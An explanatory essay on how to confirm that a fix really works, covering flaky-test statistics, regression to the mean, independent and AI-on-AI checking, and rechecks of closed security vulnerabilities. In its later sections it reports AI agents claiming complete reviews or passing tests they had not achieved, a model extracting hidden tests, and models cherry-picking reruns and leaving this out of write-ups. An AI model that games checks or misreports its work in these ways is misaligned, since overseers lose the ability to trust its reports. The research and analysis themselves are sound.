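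After 59 clean runs, a fix is about 95% likely to be real only if it had an even chance to begin with. If only one such fix in five is real, the figure is 84%. Both figures also depend on a false fix leaving the failure rate unchanged. A fix that halves the rate, from 1 run in 20 to 1 in 40, would still produce 59 clean runs 22% of the time.

The failure rate is often a guess. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, suggest using the low end of a 95% confidence interval rather than the observed rate. For a fault seen once in 10,000 runs, this raises the number of clean runs needed from about 30,000 to 169,000. By the same method, someone who has seen a fault once in 20 runs needs about 336 clean runs instead of 59.

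### When the runs aren't independent

These counts assume that runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. If a pipe leaks only while someone is using the shower upstairs, running the kitchen tap 59 times while the shower is off is closer to one test than to 59. Failures that cluster leave longer clean stretches between them, so the formula underestimates how many runs are needed.

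Kim and colleagues studied flaky tests, automated software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. They ran the tests for Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. Among about 27,000 tests, they found 62 flaky ones, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. If runs are independent, a hundred reruns have a 9.5% chance of exposing a test that fails once in a thousand runs.

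One release had no flaky tests in its 10,000 runs, although the release before it had 21 and the release after it had 18. If the runs are independent, a test that fails 9 times in 10,000 on average would pass all 10,000 runs in only about one of every 8,000 such sets. So either the release itself or the conditions on the computers probably differed. More runs under the same conditions would not have shown which.

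In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (2020), Lam, Muşlu and colleagues reran 637 Microsoft tests known to be flaky, 500 times each, on the version of the code where the company's tools had detected the flakiness. Only 119 (19%) both passed and failed during the reruns, with the share ranging from 17% to 43% across three projects. If 500 clean reruns proved a repair, most of the other tests would have seemed repaired even though no one had changed the code.

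A tester can avoid much of this waiting by making the fault more frequent. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that saved the same information in two ways and compared the results. Both results included the time to the nearest second, so the test failed only if the second changed between the two saves. When the researchers inserted a two-second delay between the saves, the test failed every time. The developers had fixed the test by making the comparison ignore the time, and the fixed version passed with the same delay.

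Deliberately recreating the conditions that triggered a failure makes one test run more informative than thousands of ordinary ones. Similarly, someone who has repaired a roof can spray it with a hose instead of waiting for rain. But the forced failure must have the same cause as the original. Adding a long enough delay can break software that was never faulty, and a hose can push water into places rain never reaches. Forcing a failure also requires some idea of the cause. Rafi and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the failures of more than 400 tests that earlier researchers or developers had reported as flaky.

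### Whether declared fixes worked

Researchers can measure false fixes of flaky tests by running each test many times after its developer has declared it fixed. Lam and colleagues came closest to doing this. They picked five tests at random from 21 that Microsoft developers had fixed by making the test wait longer for a slow operation. They ran each test 100 times with the developer's waiting time and 100 times with each of four shorter ones.

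In four of the five tests, the waiting time made no measurable difference. For example, one developer had raised it from 600 to 1,000, but the test never failed even at 100. The fifth test failed in 73% of runs when the wait was a quarter shorter than it had been before the fix. For three of the four unaffected tests, the developers had described the longer wait as the fix in their notes. Lam and colleagues concluded that these changes were probably educated guesses unrelated to the real cause.

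The experiment is good evidence that developers declare fixes without knowing whether they work, but weaker evidence that the fixes failed. The four tests never failed at any setting, so the researchers had not reproduced the original fault. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. In two of the four tests, the shortest wait the researchers tried was longer than the wait before the fix. Another change made at the same time could also have fixed the problem. Five tests from one company can't give a general rate.

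Company records look much more reassuring, but they include only the false fixes that people caught. Of 1,040 flaky tests that counted as fixed, only four (0.4%) needed another fix, in every case because the first was inadequate. The 1,040 include tests that developers had deleted, and a rare failure might not have returned during the average of 86 days since the fix. The developers also said they could rarely reproduce these failures themselves. Some guessed at a change and relied on the company's frequent test runs to reveal whether it had worked. The true share of false fixes could be much higher than 0.4%.

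*A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) classified 53 fixed tests by examining the changes. Five of the fixes (9%) made failure less likely without removing its cause. A few clean runs are unlikely to reveal that such a fix is only partial.

Over six months at Uber, Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025), in *FlakyGuard*, used an AI system to try to fix 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced 798 of the failures and produced fixes for 380. Each fix had to pass as many reruns as the system had used to reproduce the failure, 1,000 by default. That many reruns would almost certainly expose a fault that appears in 1 run in 20, but a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of staying hidden even if nothing has been fixed.

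Developers accepted 197 of the 380 fixes (52%). The rest were not all false, since developers turned some down because the code was too long, because it didn't use the company's standard tools, or because they had already fixed the test themselves. Other fixes stopped the failures by weakening the test. In one example, a test checked that a program made a certain call, but the test sometimes finished before the call happened. An easy fix is to let the test pass whether or not the program makes the call. That would stop the failures for good, but the test would no longer catch the bug it was there to find. Rerunning the test can't expose a fix like that, because its *f* is 1 however long the tester waits.

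### Problems that get better anyway

Many household and health problems improve without any help. People tend to ask for advice when a problem is at its worst, and it is likely to be milder the next time they check. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A measurement reflects a person's usual level plus some chance variation, and when the measurement is extreme, the variation probably is too. *Implementation Science Workshop* explains that this is why a very high blood pressure reading is usually followed by a lower one, even without treatment.

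Suppose someone's back pain averages 4 out of 10 and has a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next. In a week when it reaches 8, they ask an assistant for help. Even if the advice is useless, their expected pain a week later is 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6. They will probably credit the advice with the two-point drop.

Regression to the mean differs from spontaneous recovery, in which a problem goes away by itself and stays away. Someone whose cold clears up after useless advice is well, and is wrong only about why. Their trust in the source may harm them the next time they ask about something that won't clear up by itself. Someone whose back pain rises and falls, and happens to ease after the advice, may also be wrong to think the problem is over.

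Suppose a complaint clears up on its own within a week in 60% of cases. If 100 people follow useless advice, about 60 of them will recover and may credit the assistant. If good advice raises the recovery rate to 80%, and half of the available advice is good, then *s* is 80%, *f* is 60%, and one person's recovery raises the chance that their advice was good from 50% to only 57%.

A comparison group helps separate recoveries caused by the advice from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to follow the advice and 100 to wait, and 80 recover in the first group and 60 in the second. The advice then appears to have helped about 20 people in 100. If it prevented no one from recovering, about 60 of the 80 who recovered would have done so without it. With groups of this size, the estimated benefit has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either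 way. With ten people in each group and the same recovery rates, the margin would be about 39 points, too wide to show whether the advice had any effect.

The comparison group has to resemble the people who took the advice. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent group, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme. Comparing people who took the advice when they felt worst with people who felt fine would allow the same error.

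*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a comparison can change a trial's conclusion. Researchers for the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,302 people to different 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a five-point scale, they rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher than people who had not followed it, and their well-being had improved more.

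Without the control group, the benefits people reported after following the advice would look like evidence that it worked. But people in the control group who followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies reported much the same benefits, and average well-being did not detectably differ between the groups. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Both kinds of conversation might also have helped equally, which the trial can't rule out because everyone in it used a chatbot. The trial measured well-being, so it doesn't show whether the advice solved anyone's particular problem.

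A single person usually has no comparison group, but can sometimes stop the remedy and see what happens. If the problem comes and goes, stopping and restarting the remedy several times works best. Suppose a problem is absent in 60% of weeks by chance, and each week is independent. Over six weeks, someone alternates between a week with the remedy and a week without it, in an order fixed beforehand. If the remedy does nothing, the chance that the problem stays away in all three weeks with it and appears in all three without it is (0.6 × 0.4)³, or about 1.4%. Fixing the order in advance matters because a person who starts the remedy only after a bad week may credit it with an improvement that was likely anyway, through regression to the mean.

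Stopping a remedy is a weaker test of whether it worked if the problem has gone for good, because the problem will stay away whether the remedy cured it or it cleared up on its own. Nobody should stop a prescribed medicine or switch off a safety device just to learn whether it was working.

### How long to watch

The waiting times below apply only after the fix has passed the immediate tests, and they assume that someone would notice if the problem came back.

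| Type of problem | Length of watch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appears every time someone repeats a known trigger | One repeat, then the variants | A sink that leaks whenever the basin empties |
| Appears in a known share *p* of runs | About 3/*p* clean runs, or more if the rate comes from only a few failures | A software test that fails 1 run in 20 needs about 60 |
| Strikes at random times | Three times the average gap between failures | A router that drops out every ten days needs 30 days |
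| Appears only in certain conditions | Count the occasions when those conditions occur, not the days | A roof that leaks in half of all heavy storms needs five storms |
| Rises and falls by itself | Several periods with and without the remedy, if stopping is safe | Recurring mild back pain |
| Usually clears up unaided | The normal recovery time, or less if it gets worse; only a comparison group can show whether the advice helped | A common cold |
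| Stays hidden until an emergency, or because someone conceals it | No length of watch is enough; test the protection or look for the cause directly | A silent smoke alarm, or a stalker who has gone quiet |

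## Who or what should confirm the fix

Suppose a fridge has been running warm. The owner follows an assistant's advice, and the display on the door now reads 4°C. A second person who checks the display confirms only that the owner read it correctly. If the sensor behind the display is faulty, both people are wrong, but a separate thermometer on the middle shelf would show the error.

Independent confirmation is a check that doesn't share a cause of error with the advice or the person who applied it. A different person doesn't share the owner's wish to be finished. A different source of information, such as the manufacturer's manual, won't repeat a mistake in the assistant's summary. A different method tests something else, such as whether the door seal grips a sheet of paper. A different instrument avoids the faulty sensor. Each of these changes removes one shared cause of error but may leave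 others.

The table ranks common ways to confirm a fix, from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the fix | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same assistant, in the same chat, "is it fixed?" | The model, the conversation and the user's description | A wrong diagnosis that the assistant has already argued for |
| Ask the same model in a new chat | The model and the description | Anything the model usually gets wrong |
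| Ask another company's model | The description, and probably much of the training data | A common misconception, or a detail the user left out |
| Have a person read the assistant's explanation | The explanation | A good argument from a false premise |
| Have a person run a test the assistant wrote | The assistant's idea of the problem | A trigger the assistant didn't think of |
| Have a person who hasn't seen the assistant's reasoning test the original problem in their own way | The written standard for "solved" | A mistake in the standard |

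This order reflects a judgement about which checkers share the fewest causes of error with the assistant, not which are most skilled. A neighbour who knows nothing about fridges is independent of the assistant but may still miss every problem.

The last check hides the reasoning from the checker because a convincing explanation can lead the checker to repeat an error, as AI explanations did in the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues. Whoever hands over a repair for checking should therefore describe the original problem, how to trigger it and what counts as "solved", but withhold the diagnosis until the checker has a result.

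### The cost of a shared blind spot

When one fault defeats several checks at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its cost is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for reactor safety in the 1970s. Let *q* be the chance that a checker misses a false fix, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a cause both checkers share. The shared cause makes both miss together with probability β*q*. Each also misses for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)*q*, and these separate misses coincide with probability ((1 − β)*q*)². The chance that both miss is therefore about

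β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false fixes. If their misses are independent, β is 0 and both miss the same fix 4% of the time. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, both miss 10% of false fixes for that reason and another 1% by coincidence, for a total of about 11%.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
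|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 10.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the common cause affects all three checkers. When β is 0.5, adding a third checker of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate by less than one percentage point, because no number of such checkers can bring it below β*q*. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the joint miss rate about as much as halving both checkers' individual miss rates, which would bring it to 5.3%.

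If two checkers each pass every real fix and one in five false ones, approval from one of them multiplies the odds that a fix is real by five. Approval from both multiplies the odds by 25 if their mistakes are independent, but only by about nine if half of each checker's mistakes come from a shared cause.

People rarely know β for human or AI checkers, so the model is most useful for showing how much people could overlook by assuming that checkers are independent.

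### Nuclear plants, aircraft and hospital wards

At Three Mile Island, staff may have left the emergency feedwater valves closed after a test. In response to the accident there, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants in 1980 to set up a system for verifying that staff had done such work correctly.

Guidance from the US Department of Energy describes two ways for a second person to check work such as setting a valve. In independent verification, the second person checks the valve after the first has finished, with enough separation in time and distance that neither influences the other. In concurrent verification, the second person watches and confirms each step as it happens. Concurrent verification suits work where a wrong move would do immediate harm, but it gives the two people more chance to mislead each other.

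In their 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that someone doing such a check routinely misses an error 10% of the time with written materials and 20% without them, but only 1% if the check involves active work such as a special measurement. They also estimated the effect of dependence. If two people each miss 20% of errors and depend heavily on each other, the second misses 60% of what the first missed, so together they would miss 12%, close to the 11% above. These figures were mostly expert judgements, not measured rates.

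In US commercial aviation, nobody may carry out the required inspection of their own maintenance work if doing that work badly could endanger the aircraft. This safeguard can fail even when a second person signs. In January 2003, a mechanic adjusted the cables for the elevator, the tail surface that tilts the nose up and down, on a small Air Midwest airliner. The inspector who had to approve the work did not adjust the cables, but was training the mechanic on the job and shared the decisions about how to do it. The two of them skipped steps in the procedure, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that one of those steps would probably have revealed the bad adjustment. The plane, which was also too heavy towards the tail, crashed soon after take-off from Charlotte and killed all 21 people on board.

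Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. At least 92.5% of those got a "primed" check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other, and only 36 (1%) got an independent one. Where policy required double-checking, it had no detectable link with errors: the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 29% lower, although nurses who make that choice may be more careful anyway. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

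These results provide little evidence about independent double-checks, because the hospital hardly ever performed them. A small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues, published in 2018, found more benefit from having a second nurse. In a simulation with planted errors, 54% of nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial, compared with all of those working in pairs. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. But nurses may be more alert in a simulation than when they repeat the same check many times a week.

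A second check easily becomes a formality. Real errors are rare, so someone who has approved 500 correct doses expects the next one to be correct too. Each checker may also be less careful because the other is there. Two people who each miss 20% of errors independently will together miss 4%. But if having a partner makes each of them miss 45%, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful person alone. Asking the checker to record a measurement or work out the dose from scratch makes it harder to sign without looking. A manager can also occasionally insert a known error to see whether the checker catches it.

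### AI models that check AI work

AI has made second opinions easy to get, but a model that misunderstands a problem can fix the wrong thing and then write a test that the fix passes. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people its author meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too.

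Using another company's model removes only some of the shared causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this also holds for repairs, replacing a weak AI checker with a stronger one could lower *q* while raising β.

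Models may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger. Those models are now old, and preferring one's own summary is not the same as approving one's own broken repair. Still, the finding is a good reason not to tell an AI checker who wrote a fix. The question of bias also arises for the models that graded patches in the 1Password study, which a later section covers.

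Running a test is usually better than asking for an opinion, unless the model that wrote the fix also wrote the test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment with four coding agents that included hidden tests. The two agents whose actions could be read from the logs ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 over-claims across the four agents. In one, an agent reported that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. In another, the agent opened by stating that it had implemented both functions, then mentioned that its own tests failed because a package was missing, so a user who read only the first line would have been misled.

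Hiding the test works only if the agent can't reach it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

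AI review can still be useful, because a model that reads every change in seconds may catch mistakes that no person would have had time to look for. Whoever signs off on the result should welcome those catches but treat the model's approval as weak evidence that the fix works.

### How a fault gets past a reviewing agent

Some AI systems divide a repair among several agents, such as one that plans the fix, one that writes the code and one that reviews it. All of them may run on the same model, so the reviewer may not be as independent as a separate checker on a human team.

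*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied "silent failures", code changes that pass the available functional checks but contain a security vulnerability. It tested seven agent frameworks, four with several agents and three with one, on 150 security tasks in Python. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. Automatic security checks flagged 252 of the 1,030 valid results as possible silent failures, and manual review confirmed 170.

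In one task, a program had to read a file that the user named. Unless the program restricted the path, a user could type one that led outside the permitted folder and read private files. The planner's steps covered reading the file and formatting the response, but not staying inside the folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it did everything in the plan.

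The reviewer judged the code by the plan, so the review had the same gap as the plan. In Reason's terms, that gap was a latent condition. Bai and colleagues traced 87 of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent systems (76%) to planning or design, before any agent had written code. A reviewer needs the original request and a list of what could go wrong, because comparing the code with the plan can't reveal what the plan left out.

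The reviewing agents rarely flagged the vulnerability in these cases, but this doesn't establish their catch rate, because the 170 cases include only failures that reached the final output. Any vulnerability that a reviewer caught and the engineer then fixed would be excluded. Measuring the reviewers' benefit would require running the same systems with and without reviewers.

The study gives good evidence of shared causes. On four tasks, six of the seven frameworks produced a silent failure with the same type of vulnerability. If every result had failed independently at the average rate of about 16.5%, we would expect only about 0.02 of the 150 tasks to have six or more silent failures. The common cause could be the model, the wording of the tasks or their difficulty, since the frameworks shared all three. The researchers also chose some later tasks to explore patterns they had already seen,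 which could inflate the overlap. Still, someone who ran six of these frameworks on one of those four tasks and took their agreement as six confirmations would have been badly misled.

### Giving one agent responsibility for the whole

Even when agents could find a problem, each may leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who do less in an emergency when others are present.

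*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on the same work. In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

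The agents could not meet both goals at once, so they had to decide which to favour. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The main measure was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

In the basic team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and eight coders each did one. The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

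Ordinary review did not reliably close these gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Two other changes worked better. One was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. The other was a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table shows average results across five models, each compared with the basic team.

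| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The last column comes from a statistical analysis of whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, and once the analysis accounted for this difference, the gap between single agents and teams was no longer statistically significant. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious in their own parts.

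The result fits diffusion of responsibility well but doesn't prove it. The agents' behaviour was not randomly assigned, and an AI model identified it by reading the transcripts after learning how each program had performed. That knowledge could have influenced its labels, although the model had to support each label with a quotation. In a second task, a news recommender, the safety gap was smaller and the three behaviours explained part of it consistently for only one model. Combining the lead and the document was again the most reliable remedy, but it left Claude Opus 4.6 eight points behind the single agent. All the models came from Anthropic.

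The experiment also measured a choice between conflicting goals, and a team that favours the budget has not necessarily produced a false fix. The relevant finding here is the failure to test the finished product. If three people each confirm part of a repair, somebody with the authority to reject or change it still has to test the whole repair. If a lead makes the last change, somebody else should repeat the test, because the lead is now one of the fixers.

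### When agents report their own success

Users often read only an agent's closing message. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared these messages with logs of what the agents had done. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and planted one to four defects in each set. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory.

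The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
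| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. False assurance comes from the runs in the last two rows. In 622 (63%) of the 988 runs without an admission, the agent left files unopened and didn't disclose this in its report.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. An AI judge decided what each report claimed, but the log records whether a file was opened, so the central finding doesn't depend on guessing what the agent intended.

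In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to use helper agents increased the share of runs that covered every file but did not make the reports reliable. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. One possible reason appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote as acknowledging that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

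Several 2026 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, cover this kind of misreporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Coding Deception", and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, describes a model newer than Claude Opus 5 as less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had completed tasks. Newer models are therefore not consistently better or worse at reporting their work accurately.

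An agent that scores well on one of these tests may not do as well on other work. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gives Claude Fable 5 a figure of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review test, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. The two tests used different tasks and definitions, so both figures can be right. Someone who relies on an agent for file reviews should give more weight to the second figure, because it measures that kind of work and comes from people who didn't build the model.

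A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method for AI models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

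After adjusting for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, so chance variation made their methods look better. Their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

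Picking the best of several runs can produce a large false gain. If a useless method's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten independent runs will average about 1.5 points. Running the method once more, and counting the result whatever it is, exposes the false gain because the expected score on that run is zero.

Owen and Bye report that the misleading claims forced researchers to check every result, which removed much of the benefit of using AI. A user can reduce that work by asking the agent for details that are easy to check against a log, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran, the tests that failed and the number of attempts. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because a list the agent writes from memory would also need checking.

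### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a checker can be almost fully independent of whoever wrote the proof. People and AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program at its core checks whether each step follows from the rules. The author's reputation and the persuasiveness of any explanation don't affect the result.

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a bank asks an AI to prove that its software never lets a customer withdraw more than their balance. The AI writes the statement "the balance after a withdrawal is never below zero" and proves it in Lean. If the statement uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, then 30 − 50 equals 0. The calculated balance can't fall below zero whatever the software does, so the checker would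 accept the proof even if the software let a customer withdraw $50 from an account containing $30.

Someone other than the author of the proof should read the statement and the definitions it uses. For a well-known conjecture this is manageable, because mathematicians agree on what it means and can compare the formal version with the usual one. The reader should also check which assumptions the proof relies on. Lean lets an author add new assumptions or mark a gap to fill in later, and it can list both.

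For software, the reader also has to ask whether the formal description matches the program that will run. A proof about withdrawals may not cover two withdrawals made at the same moment, or a fault in the cash machine. A proof can't establish what the rule should be. In Saxe's example of medical records, an AI could prove that only doctors have access, but the hospital would still have to decide whether nurse practitioners need it.

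## What security teams find when they recheck closed vulnerabilities

Large organisations close millions of security problems a year and keep records of them. Some pay outsiders to attack the repaired systems again, which shows how often problems marked closed are still there. These records rarely show whether AI helped with a fix, but anyone who signs off an AI assistant's work relies on the same kinds of evidence.

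### The life of a vulnerability

Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a patch and publish it, usually with a CVE number that identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder by convention waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first. This gives users time to update.

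Every organisation that uses the software then has to repair its own machines. When a scanner finds the flaw on a machine, someone opens a ticket. An administrator installs the patch, and someone closes the ticket when the next scan no longer reports the flaw. If attackers got in before the patch, someone also has to find and remove them.

People record at least five different things as "fixed":

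| Record | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket closed | Someone marked the work as finished | Nobody may have changed anything, for example because a manager accepted the risk |
| Patch installed | The new files are on the machine | The program may still be running the old code, or another copy of the flaw may remain |
| Scanner silent | The scan found no sign of the flaw on the machines it reached | The scan may have missed a machine, or lacked the login rights to look inside it |
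| Exploit fails | One attack no longer works in one place | Another attack may still reach the flaw |
| Intruder removed | Investigators closed every way in that they found | The intruder may have another way in, or stolen passwords that still work |

A second copy of a flaw is easy to overlook. Dumitraș (2015) describes an analysis of how patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities reached 8.4 million Windows computers. One flaw affected both Adobe Flash Player and Adobe Reader, because Reader contained its own copy of the code that plays Flash files. The two programs received updates separately, so someone could update Flash Player and still have the flaw in Reader.

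A scanner without login rights can only send requests over the network and draw conclusions from the replies, such as a program's version number. With login rights, it can list the software on the machine. If someone changes the password the scanner uses, the next scan may still finish and report fewer flaws, which looks like progress. A machine missing from the scan has the same effect. A clean scan therefore means little unless the security team knows how many machines the scanner should have examined and how many it logged in to. If it reached 940 machines out of 1,000, the other 60 may well include laptops that have been switched off for a month and missed the patch too.

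Repeating the attack is stronger evidence, but its scope is narrow. *Revalidate penetration test findings*, AWS's instructions for an automated testing service, explains that a retest repeats the steps for the selected finding and doesn't look for new flaws or test other parts of the application.

### What organisations accept as fixed

Vicarius' *The 7% who fixed it* (2026) surveyed 300 organisations. Half counted a vulnerability as remediated only after a rescan or similar check verified the fix. Another 18% did so after creating and assigning a ticket, 13% after installing a patch without checking it, and 18% after their leaders formally accepted the risk.

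The testing company Horizon3.ai surveyed 750 security leaders and practitioners for *The State of Assumed Security* (2026). Nearly half of the chief information security officers said their organisations rescan after patching, 30% said they try to exploit the flaw, and 17% said they assume the problem is closed. Yet 93% said they could prove that their organisation had taken reasonable, validated steps to prevent a breach.

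Both companies sell products that check fixes, so they benefit if readers conclude that too few people check them. Vicarius also argues that a loose definition of "remediated" predicts breaches. In its survey, 91% of organisations with loose definitions had an incident in the past year through a vulnerability they already knew about, compared with 66% of those that required verification.

That gap is probably misleading. The stricter group includes 20 organisations that reported full automation, a single platform, no handoffs between teams and no incidents. If the group has about 150 members, excluding those 20 raises its incident rate to about 76%. Their answers are identical, so some respondents may have chosen the most flattering option every time. Organisations that verify their fixes probably do other things well too.

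### Closed findings that were still open

The best-known remediation figures measure how fast organisations close vulnerabilities, which can't show whether the fixes worked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue that they had to deal with in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43.

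The scanning company Qualys contributed data to Verizon's report, yet *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to closure. Each record in the Qualys data covers one vulnerability on one machine (*The Broken Physics of Remediation*, Qualys, 2026). An organisation hasn't fully patched a vulnerability until it has dealt with every affected machine, which probably accounts for much of the difference from Verizon's figure. In the Qualys data, 35% of records were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability.

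Averages can hide as much as medians do. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), found that its customers had resolved about 50% of their high-risk findings overall, but the median customer had resolved 86%. Both can be true if a few customers have many unresolved findings. Suppose nine companies each fix nine findings out of ten, and a tenth company fixes nine out of 90. Together they fix half of the findings, but the median company fixes 90%.

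To learn whether fixes worked, someone has to attack them again. AppSec Labs, another company that sells penetration tests, published its retest records from October 2021 to August 2026. It had reported 4,956 findings to clients, who sent back 1,237 fixes for checking. Of these, 1,159 got a definite verdict:

| What the last retest found | Number of fixes | Percentage of the 1,159 |
|---|---|---|
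| The flaw was gone | 846 | 73% |
| Part of the flaw remained | 131 | 11% |
| The flaw was still there | 176 | 15% |
| The client had only mitigated the flaw | 6 | 0.5% |

About 27% of the fixes that clients thought were finished were incomplete, even after some had gone through several rounds. The most common kind of partial fix closed the hole the testers had demonstrated but left similar ones nearby open. In one example, the testers showed that a user could open someone else's record. The developers added the missing permission check to that part of the program, but not to the part next to it, which had the same fault. The attack in the report no longer worked, so the developers had good reason to think they had succeeded.

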